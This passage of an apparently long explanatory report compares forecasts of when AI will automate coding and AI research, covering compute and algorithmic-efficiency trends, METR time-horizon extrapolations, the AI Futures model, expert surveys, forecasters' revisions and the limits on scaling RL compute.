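This formula uses effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If physical compute quadruples and better algorithms halve the amount needed for the same result, effective compute grows eightfold.

Earlier forecasters had also predicted when AGI would arrive by comparing computers with the human brain. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the roboticist Hans Moravec used this method in 1988 to predict AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each used similar estimates to predict AGI in the late 2020s.

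Cotra's median was around 2050, which now looks late to most people in the debate, but much of her reasoning held up. Progress since 2020 has come largely from more compute, as she expected, and she came close on how much companies would be willing to spend and how fast the price of compute would fall. Her big mistake was assuming that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. A 2025 assessment by John Crox, using Epoch AI's data, put the rate at about 200%.

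If algorithms become 30% more efficient each year, they are 14 times as efficient after a decade. At 200% a year, they are 59,000 times as efficient. Suppose the compute needed is a trillion times the compute available, and physical compute grows 3.6-fold each year, which is Epoch's figure. The wait is then 18 years at the 30% rate Cotra assumes, and under 12 years at the 200% rate.

Cotra based her estimate mainly on image-recognition research, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a famous image classifier, halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. She assumed a longer halving time because she suspected that progress would be slower on a harder, less well-defined problem. Later research suggested the opposite. Matching AlexNet was a fairly easy task by then, with few improvements left to find, while the frontier had much more room for improvement. She had also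 warned that she had thought about this part of the model the least.

In 2023 the forecaster Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which brought the median forward to 2043. With newer data on compute and algorithms, the same model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Cotra moved her own forecast to 2040 in 2022. By November 2026 she was working at METR and, according to Mother Jones, said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year.

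The method described what drives progress fairly well but predicted the date poorly, because one badly estimated growth rate was enough to shift the forecast by many years.

### Extending the time-horizon trend

Forecasters now have a more direct measure than the brain, since they can see how long a task current systems complete. If the time horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the wait for a longer task is

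wait = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

Extrapolating the trend in time horizons is the simplest way to forecast month-long tasks, but the result depends heavily on the starting point. The table below shows when AI would complete tasks of 167 hours, about a working month, starting from three of the horizons in the previous section. It uses doubling times of 4 months, close to the recent rate, and 7 months, METR's original estimate for the period since 2019.

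| Starting point | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tests, 50% success: 16 hours in May 2026 | mid-2027 | spring 2028 |
| METR's tests, 80% success: 70 minutes in February 2026 | mid-2028 | spring 2030 |
| OpenAI's own research tasks, 80% success: 16 minutes in October 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |

The dates in this table span almost five years, a spread that could exist even if every forecaster agreed that the trend will continue. The last row is especially uncertain. OpenAI's 80% horizon hardly changed between March and October 2026, so even a 7-month doubling time may be optimistic there. On the other hand, a month of work for OpenAI's own researchers is probably longer than a month on METR's scale.

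Naam considers such extrapolations far too optimistic. He reads the influential forecasts as implying that by 2027 AI systems will complete tasks that take people years.

Forecasts also depend on which horizon is needed. A month at 80% success might be enough to automate a company's programming, or it might take a horizon of 100 years. Kokotajlo gave both figures in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* to show how uncertain he was. Going from a month to 100 years takes a little over ten more doublings, or about three and a half years at the faster rate and six at the slower one.

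Finally, the doubling time may change. Kokotajlo suspected in December 2025 that doubling had been fast since 2024 because companies were rapidly scaling up RL, and that it would slow back down once RL made up most of training compute.

### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project built its model to deal with some of these problems. The model starts with METR's trend but replaces calendar time with effective compute. Its predicted progress therefore slows if chip production or investment slows, and accelerates if AI systems speed up research. The project runs the model many times with different parameter values to get a range of dates.

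The model divides progress into three stages. The first ends with an automated coder (AC), reached when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The second ends with the SAR and mainly requires research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. An AC without research taste could run experiments quickly, but people would still have to decide which ones were worth running. In the third stage, AI systems that have taken over research improve themselves.

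One of the most important parameters in the first stage controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the one before. Suppose a company needs nine more doublings, and the first takes four months:

- If every doubling takes the same time, the company needs 36 months.
- If each takes 10% less time than the last, it needs about 25 months.
- If each takes 10% more, it needs about 54 months.

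The authors favour the version in which doublings get easier. They argue that AI systems will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, which would make the time horizon infinite. A horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite, so the doublings must get faster at some point. That seems right if such systems are possible, but the argument does not establish when the doublings start to speed up, which could be decades after AI systems can do month-long tasks.

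This choice had a large effect on Kokotajlo's forecast. In December 2025, his version of the model had the AC arriving in 2029. When he switched to constant doublings and changed nothing else, the date moved to 2034. With constant doublings at the faster recent rate of one every four months, the date was 2030.

A similar parameter governs the third stage. Once AI does all the research, each improvement in research taste helps to find the next one, but good ideas also become harder to find. In the median case from December 2025, the second effect was stronger, so each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last if better taste were the only source of progress. In 38% of the simulations, though, the doublings got faster, which can produce an intelligence explosion with no additional hardware.

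The authors say that data supports only some of the parameters and that they chose the others by intuition. The model's median for the AC was late 2030, but Eli Lifland, one of the authors, moved his own to mid-2032, mostly to allow for mistakes he hadn't yet found. He gave a 10% chance of an AC by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would take until after 2085.

By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had become less comfortable relying on time horizons. They wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an AC. They now prefer coding uplift, which measures how much faster AI makes a company's engineers. The model extrapolates uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1 means no benefit. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, that quantity is 0.5. Doubling it once brings the uplift to 2, a second doubling brings it to 3, and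 a third to 5.

They also extrapolate from revenue. The December 2025 version started with about $20 billion a year at the leading AI companies, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. No industry has ever sustained that growth rate, and the authors give the method limited weight.

For the November update they tried several approaches to dating the SAR:

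| Method | Date of a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in AI research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extending the increase in research speed-up per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending self-reported gains in productivity | mid-2028 |
| Keeping only simulations that match the AI-driven speed-up of November 2026 | February 2027 |

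The last date moves later if the simulations must also match the smaller speed-up of May 2026. The range looks narrow, but several of the methods depend on Anthropic's figures or METR's study of the company. If these sources overstate how much AI is speeding up research, most of the dates in the table are too early. The authors published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

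### Surveys and prediction platforms

The other common approach is to ask people, which avoids relying on a single model and can account for considerations that nobody knows how to quantify. But *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* argues that most AI experts have not thought much about forecasting AGI, and the way people answer suggests this may be right.

In its survey, AI Impacts asked for the same forecast in two ways and got very different answers. Some researchers saw a list of years and gave the probability that the milestone would happen by each, while others saw a list of probabilities and gave the year for each.

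Forecasts can also have conditions that are easy to miss. FRI's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel gave a median probability of 80%. The panel's answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), so an unconditional median would be later.

Prediction platforms such as Metaculus let people update their forecasts as news arrives, which they can't do in a survey once it closes. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cited a combined forecast from Metaculus and Manifold, another prediction platform, of a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. The Metaculus date from July 2026 is later, October 2032, but it comes from a single question with its own definition, so the difference doesn't show that forecasters became more cautious.

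In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano says that no quantitative model or comparable set of past events could supply a probability of AI takeover, and that anyone who gives one is expressing a subjective opinion. His estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year may have somewhat more evidence behind it, but it is also a judgement.

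### How much of the disagreement is about definitions?

AI Impacts' survey has the clearest example of a gap that comes from definitions. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for machines that can fully automate every occupation. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so a machine that is better at every task should be able to do every job. The respondents may have pictured different things when they read "task" and "occupation", or they may not have thought it through. Either way, the two dates don't represent the views of two opposing camps.

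Comparing medians can also make a disagreement look bigger than it is. Alexander's median of 2034 is seven years after the AI Futures Project's date for a SAR, but he gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027. The AI Futures forecasters give a 35–65% chance of an even more demanding milestone before 2028. They are more confident than he is, but he would not be very surprised if they were right.

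Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about how likely the same event is. When Patel brought them together in November 2026, Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at 10–20%. The main reason for the difference, according to Erdil, is that Kokotajlo expects AI systems to make research far more efficient even with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. Each improvement would then help find the next, and ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil thinks this could happen but sees too little evidence to consider it likely.

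Karthik Tadepalli disputes a different step. His explainer largely confirmed METR's findings, but he grew uncomfortable with the conclusions others were drawing from them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR studied the automation of AI research, so its findings are evidence about the SAR. The AI Futures model treats the step from the SAR to a TED-AI as one more milestone in AI research, but people with long timelines often think that further progress requires data from fields outside AI, which could be slow to collect. METR's study gives them no reason to abandon that view.

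This objection matters a lot for ordinary long tasks. An AI research project usually produces a number, such as a benchmark score, but the accounts department can take months to judge new invoicing software. If Tadepalli is right, AI could take over AI research in 2027 and still be unreliable at the invoicing project for years.

Karpathy argues that capable agents are a decade away because today's agents lack several abilities that an employee needs. For instance, they don't keep learning on the job, so a person can't tell an agent something once and expect it to remember. He compares agents to self-driving cars, which were impressive in demonstrations many years before they became a product. In his experience, going from 90% to 99% reliability takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%, and a useful product may need several more steps like that. He also criticises RL because a model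 learns so little from each long attempt.

Kokotajlo agrees that continual learning is one of the more plausible obstacles, along with the large amount of data AI systems need to learn something. But he thinks companies may be able to automate AI research without solving either problem. A company could keep retraining its models on the experience of all its agents, and the automated researchers could then work on whatever was still missing. He and Karpathy therefore disagree partly about whether these problems will be solved before AI research is automated. Karpathy expects people to spend years on them, while Kokotajlo expects AI to do much of that work.

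Alexander is in between. He thinks AI is already intelligent enough for most knowledge work, but fails because it gets confused, has poor awareness of its situation and tends to invent facts. He thinks these weaknesses are shrinking about as fast as the time horizon is growing. He also thinks a worldwide compute shortage around 2028 could cause a delay, and that agents may need a better form of memory than the notes they now write for themselves.

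### How accurate have the forecasters been?

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both earlier and later. Many readers took the title of *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, as its central forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, the milestone they used at the time, was 2030.

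In December 2025 the group published a new model that put full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than the old one did. Most of the change came from fixing problems in the earlier model, which left out the increasing difficulty of finding software improvements and had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research in the meantime. Correcting how the model handled AI-assisted research added about two years. Expecting slower growth in compute and staff added about one more year, and accounting for the compute that experiments use added another.

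Kokotajlo's median for a SAR was then 2031. By August 2026 he gave an even chance of one before 2029, and in November he thought 2027 slightly more likely than not. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved his date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Mowshowitz quotes Lifland as moving his median for the SAR from about 2030 to 2027 during November.

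The November update also revealed a new error. Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Their biggest correction in December had been to lower their estimate of how much AI speeds up research, so if METR is right, they overcorrected. They don't yet know why. Mowshowitz thinks they and others should have changed their forecasts months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing similar changes for some time.

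The group has also graded its scenario, estimating that events were moving, on average, at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, according to the newsletter Second Thoughts. Revenue at the leading companies had reached 80% of the predicted level, but the speed-up of research had reached only 17%. The newsletter notes that the 65% mostly reflects measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, which are only indirectly related to what AI can do in practice. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction.

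Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, so its record will soon be easier to judge. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, credits the company for making a prediction but criticises it for leaving the milestone vague and offering no intermediate predictions that people could check. Redwood tries to make the prediction precise and considers it unlikely to come true.

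Forecasters with later dates have also made mistakes. FRI says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to doubt the panel's 2050 forecast, though someone who underestimates next year's test scores may still be right about how long it will take to automate every office job.

Another mistake helps explain why people who follow AI closely can have such different impressions of it. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* corrects an earlier expectation that the time horizon on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check would be about 4 times METR's figure. It turned out to be around 20 times as long, and possibly over 100. For randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the paper estimates that the horizon is only 2 or 3 times shorter than METR's, and finds no sign that this gap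 is growing quickly. Naam's estimates for OpenAI and Google put the gap at more than 30 times, and growing. AI could therefore handle a month-long project with good automatic tests well before it can build the invoicing software, but forecasters still disagree by a factor of ten about how far behind the messier work is.

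## How fast can training compute, and the share spent on RL, keep growing?

RL compute can grow much faster than total training compute only until parity, when RL uses as much compute as pretraining. Total training compute for the largest models has been growing four- to fivefold a year. A chart from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, suggests that xAI reached parity in July 2025. The other leading companies have not said how close they are.

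### How much compute do the best models use?

In May 2025, Epoch AI estimated that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. Later that year, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5...* (2025) put the growth at fivefold a year for the models that use the most compute. A tenfold increase takes about 20 months at the lower rate and 17 months at the higher.

The best models have often used much less compute than the largest ones. According to Epoch, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4. That is growth of at most about 1.6 times a year. Some models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, used more but did not clearly outperform their rivals.

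Anthropic described a similar pattern in December 2026, when it said that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that Anthropic later confirmed that this figure includes RL. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, so these models used less than five times as much. If they had followed the trend of fourfold growth per year from GPT-4, they would have used around 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

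Anthropic's largest models may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware, replied to backslashN that the statement covers only "most" models, so Mythos and Fable could have used more. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud were the first models big enough to make full use of 10²⁷ FLOP.

The companies' total computing capacity has grown faster than the compute used to train a typical leading model. Epoch estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. Much of that money pays for experiments. A company in this position can make its next model much larger by moving compute from other uses, without waiting for a new data centre, but only once or twice.

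### Did pretraining stall?

In late 2024, news reports claimed that larger pretraining runs were no longer improving models enough to justify their cost. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that GPT-4.5, which disappointed many people when it came out in February 2025, seemed to support these reports. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) also found that GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, which had the largest pretraining runs it knew of, didn't seem much better than models trained with far less compute. Most reports blamed a shortage of good data, but Redwood thought the evidence was also consistent with low returns from adding more data of reasonable quality. It also noted that GPT-4.5 was better than OpenAI's other models in many respects and had probably not had very effective RL.

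Epoch explains GPT-5's smaller size mainly by cost. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for later training. New RL methods then made later training so productive that a developer could cut pretraining roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training could match an older one with $200 million of pretraining and the same amount of later training. OpenAI was also in a hurry because Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding, and experiments on a bigger model would have taken longer. Epoch expected compute to start growing again with GPT-6.

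On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published better evidence, the log-perplexity of its models since GPT-3.5, which is their prediction error from pretraining. Researchers calculate it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each correct next token, then averaging the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model with a log-perplexity of 0.99 typically gives the correct token a probability of about 37%. That probability rises to about 40% at 0.91 and 47% at 0.76.

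The table below combines figures from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which tests the models on the company's own code, with scores on Anthropic's internal capabilities index (AECI). The AECI scores come from Anthropic's reply to OpenAI, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

| Model | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
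| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| The model that began producing OpenAI's major results in mathematics | 0.76 | – |

OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved from GPT-4 to o3, so the 22-point rise in AECI from GPT-4o to o3 must have come almost entirely from RL and longer reasoning. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, says pretraining stayed flat through GPT-5.2 in late 2025, except for GPT-4.5. Pretraining still worked, since GPT-4.5's larger run reduced prediction error, but it had become a worse use of compute than RL.

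Pretraining then sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he points out that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of data. Anthropic's figures make an artefact less likely, because the pretraining error of an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 was also sharply lower, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

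None of these figures shows how much compute the improvement took. OpenAI's chart has dates on its horizontal axis, and Raschka says he would love to see the same plot with training FLOP. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a smaller extent to automation. Most likely, OpenAI put little extra compute into pretraining for almost three years while it scaled up RL, then started scaling pretraining again. If so, the compute RL needs to match pretraining has been rising again since early 2026, because the pretraining run is larger.

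### How much do better methods add?

Better algorithms and data also raise effective compute, but estimates of how much vary widely.

Epoch's data implied a rate of about threefold a year, as the previous section explained. In *What's going on with AI progress and trends?*, Redwood estimated overall progress at about 4.5-fold a year, and the part that reduces pretraining error at somewhat less than threefold. The difference between Redwood's two figures comes from improvements such as RL, which make a model more useful without making it better at predicting text.

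Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the contributions of data and model design directly, at a small scale. They took a publicly known training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two effects were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a combined efficiency gain of about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

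That estimate may not apply to the largest models. The biggest runs in the experiment used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a ten-millionth of Anthropic's 10²⁶. Patel and Han suspect that carefully selecting data helps small models more, because a large model has enough capacity to learn from almost anything. An experiment with small models also can't measure what they argue was the main benefit of better designs, which was to make very large runs possible by stopping training from becoming unstable or running out of memory.

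Companies have made much bolder claims. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) says that the company matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about 50 times less compute. Magic is describing its own product, though, and compares it with published models rather than with the private methods of OpenAI or Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in December 2026 that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms, not just more compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The small size of most Claude models supports his claim. *My picture of the present in AI* also guesses that algorithms account for 60–80% of overall progress.

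The comparison model can also distort these estimates. If a company uses enormous compute to make up for poor methods, the next company to match its model will appear to be hugely more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) avoids a different problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale, so that models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks.

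The uncertainty about the rate of algorithmic progress is large enough to matter as much as the growth of physical compute. If physical compute grows fourfold a year, effective compute grows 7.6-fold at Patel and Han's rate, 12-fold at Epoch's and 18-fold at Redwood's. At Redwood's rate, effective compute would still grow 11-fold a year if growth in physical compute slowed to 2.5-fold.

### Why RL could grow faster than the total

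RL began as a very small part of training. Epoch AI collected the few public figures in May 2025. The RL stage of Phi-4-reasoning used less than 0.01% as much compute as its pretraining, and that of Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used less than 1%. Both models had already learned from reasoning examples generated by other companies' models, so they are weak evidence of how much RL compute it takes to advance the frontier. DeepSeek-R1 is better evidence. Its RL stage generated about 2 trillion tokens and used around 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 20% of its pretraining compute, at a cost of about $1 million.

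The table shows what happens to the training bill when a developer spends $100 million on pretraining and keeps multiplying RL by ten.

| RL compared with pretraining | Total bill | Increase from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $101 million | – |
| 10% | $110 million | 1.09 times |
| 100% (parity) | $200 million | 1.8 times |
| 10 times | $1.1 billion | 5.5 times |
| 100 times | $10.1 billion | 9.2 times |

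The first two tenfold increases together roughly double the bill. The next one, from parity, multiplies it by 5.5. A company with OpenAI's 2025 budget of $9 billion for research compute could pay for that step, but the step after it would cost more than the entire budget. (Falling chip prices would help somewhat.)

How soon a developer reaches parity depends on how small RL is at the start and how much faster it grows than pretraining:

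years to parity = log₁₀(pretraining compute / RL compute) / (g_RL − g_pre)

Here g_RL and g_pre are the growth of RL and pretraining compute in orders of magnitude per year. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1 and used ten times as much RL compute to train it. Tenfold growth every four months gives a g_RL of 3, and fourfold annual growth in pretraining gives a g_pre of 0.6, so the gap shrinks by 2.4 orders of magnitude a year. At these rates, a developer whose RL compute starts at 1% of its pretraining compute would reach parity in 2 / 2.4 years, or ten months. Starting from DeepSeek's 20%, it would take three and a half months.

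On this basis, Epoch predicted that RL would catch up within about a year if it kept growing at the same pace. The prediction relied heavily on the jump from o1 to o3, which Epoch read off a chart whose horizontal axis OpenAI's presenters never explained. If RL instead grew only tenfold a year, a developer starting at 1% would need five years to catch up.

Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, RL scaling becomes much slower. Suppose total training compute keeps growing fourfold a year. A tenfold increase in RL compute, which used to take four months, would then take 15 months if the developer froze pretraining compute and gave all the growth to RL, or 20 months if both grew at the same rate. Freezing pretraining helps only briefly, because RL soon makes up nearly all the training compute.

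### How close are companies to parity now?

When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which pretraining and RL compute appeared about equal. Ord took this as a sign that the company had reached parity. In October 2025 he thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached it but were probably close. He estimated that developers had by then increased RL compute about a million-fold while at most doubling their training bills. Another million-fold increase would multiply the bill by about a million. Even if total compute kept growing fourfold every year, an increase that large would take about ten years.

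OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have not disclosed in 2026 what share of their training compute goes to RL, so the current share is unknown. OpenAI's log-perplexity figures don't reveal it, because log-perplexity doesn't account for RL. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes the same point about Anthropic's loss curve.

Anthropic's figure of 10²⁶ FLOP is an upper limit on the total training compute of most of its 2026 models, so RL in these models must have used less than about 170 times the compute of DeepSeek-R1's RL stage. If RL compute had kept growing tenfold every four months from R1's level in January 2025, it would have reached 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year later, six times that limit. RL compute in these models has therefore probably grown more slowly than the early trend, but it could still be anything from a small part of the total to most of it.

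Even a published figure for the share of compute spent on RL might be hard to interpret. Developers run many experiments to find good RL problems and methods, and the final run's total doesn't include the compute those experiments use. A larger model may also generate training examples for a smaller one, and there is no agreed rule for whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to generate them.

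### Data centres, power and chips

After parity, RL growth depends on how fast the whole budget can grow, and larger budgets take longer to turn into working computers. Epoch AI estimated how long a company takes to go from planning compute to using it at each level of investment.

| Investment | Main constraint | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
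| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building an advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in investment adds roughly a year of delay. These delays add up because investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. They would rather pay for a tenfold expansion, see whether the resulting products make money, and then decide about the next. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centres in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

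OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025, and this stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. On that trend it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch expects longer lead times to delay this to about 2035. Epoch also expects growth in the size of training runs to slow later than growth in total compute, since a company can keep enlarging its runs for another year or two by giving them a bigger share of its compute.

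Builders can sometimes beat these lead times. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, although a project of that size normally takes up to two years. Companies can also apply for permits before they have the money. Epoch still thinks a slowdown is likely, but concedes that the effect could be smaller than it estimates.

By 2026, data centre construction had not obviously slowed. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year. Chip supply was growing more slowly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, slower than during a surge in 2023.

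A company's compute can grow faster than the world's chip supply only if the company takes a larger share of that supply. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so they have some room to increase their share. But if a company started with 10% of the world's compute and grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, it would have half of the total in under three and a half years. Its growth would then have to slow towards that of chip production. At 2.5-fold a year, the first tenfold increase in RL compute after parity would take at least 22 months.

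New generations of chips also take time to arrive in large numbers. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* predicts that most of Nvidia's Rubin Ultra systems, announced for 2027, will not be installed until 2029. These systems matter partly for their memory, since a model runs much more efficiently if it fits within a group of closely connected chips. A comment on *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that Nvidia's older eight-chip servers, with 0.64 terabytes of memory, suited models of up to about 900 billion parameters, while a rack of Amazon's chips with 6 terabytes could suit a model of 3 trillion. This efficiency also matters for RL, because the model has to generate an enormous number of attempts.

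*Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects that pretraining compute will grow only 11-fold between the models of 2028 and those of 2031, or about 2.2-fold a year. It also projects a worsening shortage of training data, with the supply falling from a quarter of the ideal amount to a fifteenth. Poorer returns from pretraining could lead companies to spend more of their budgets on RL, but suitable RL tasks are also scarce.

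### Spending to 2030

The $500 billion Stargate project, which is building data centres for OpenAI, should exceed 9 gigawatts of capacity by 2029, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That is a thirtyfold increase from the 0.3 gigawatts running at the time of the estimate. Meta expects its Hyperion site, with more than 1.5 gigawatts, in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that the number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would rise from 10 by 2026 to over 200 by 2030.

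According to Epoch, capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion. Another tenfold increase would take close to a tenth of the world's economic output, so higher spending alone can't keep compute growing for much longer. Cheaper and better chips would have to provide more of the growth, or AI revenue would have to become a large part of the economy.

Companies may also choose to slow down. In the article that disclosed its pretraining figures, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on log-perplexity, and not cross them until they can monitor their models better. Kaplan objected that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers to rely more on RL. A company that reached the limit could keep pretraining fixed and put all its additional compute into RL, which would take it past parity sooner.

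## How much capability does more RL compute buy?

On the mathematics test in OpenAI's published charts, each tenfold increase in RL compute added about 15 percentage points to a model's score. Letting the finished model reason for ten times as long added about 30 points. In October 2025, Toby Ord concluded that further RL would soon cost too much for what it adds. In experiments since then, gains from RL have been smooth and fairly predictable. But with language models, researchers have only checked the predictions up to about three times their starting compute.

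### Ord's argument

OpenAI released two charts with o1 that show how the model's score on AIME, a math competition for strong American high-school students, rose with RL compute and with inference compute. A roughly hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

The RL line is therefore about half as steep. Because the compute axis is logarithmic, the same gain takes about twice as many orders of magnitude of RL compute. If going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much inference compute, it takes about 100², or 10,000, times as much RL compute.

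In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a November 2025 revision of his October essay, Ord checks this slope against a chart from the launch of o3. The chart covers three orders of magnitude of o1's training and one more of o3's, on another version of AIME. The score rose from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points per order of magnitude. The figure of 10,000 is rounded, since extending the o1 line gives about 4,300 and extending the o3 line gives about 7,400. With either estimate, RL needs far more compute than inference does.

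Inference compute provides a way to compare RL with pretraining. In two older estimates, one by Andy Jones based on AI systems that play board games and one by Epoch AI, 1,000 times as much inference compute improves performance about as much as 100 times as much training compute. Each GPT generation up to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times the pretraining compute of the one before. By these estimates, matching the gain from one generation would take 1,000 times as much inference compute or a million times as much RL compute, because RL compute must grow by twice as many orders of magnitude as inference compute for the same gain.

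| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 100 times the inference takes AIME from 20% to 80% | Measured. Claude 3.7 Sonnet on AIME and several OpenAI models on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles have similar slopes |
| 100 times the RL takes AIME from 33% to 66% | Measured, for o1 |
| 10,000 times the RL takes AIME from 26% to 88% | Measured, for o1 and o3 together |
| 10 times the RL is worth 3 times the inference on other tests | Partly measured. o3 matched o1 with a third of the tokens, and GPT-5 matched o3 with a third, but GPT-5's RL compute is a guess |
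| 1,000 times the inference is worth 100 times the pretraining | Borrowed from work that predates reasoning models |
| A million times the RL is worth one GPT generation | Calculated from the steps above |

The million-fold figure is much less certain than the comparison of slopes, because it assumes that 1,000 times the inference is needed to replace 100 times the pretraining. If 100 times the inference were enough, a GPT generation would need 10,000 times the RL compute. If it took 10,000 times the inference, a generation would need 100 million times the RL compute.

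Ord illustrates a million-fold increase with Grok 4, which xAI trained in a data centre with 200,000 chips. xAI would have to replace every chip with five new data centres of the same size and use five years of the world's electricity. Even if his estimate were a hundred times too high, the increase would be out of reach. The effect of the next one or two orders of magnitude matters more in practice, because RL gets much more expensive after parity. In October, Ord thought a tenfold increase might bring one more jump in reasoning ability. He has since revised this, saying that 10 or 100 times the compute might bring "another jump or two", after which he expects cheap RL scaling to end.

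### How much comes from longer reasoning?

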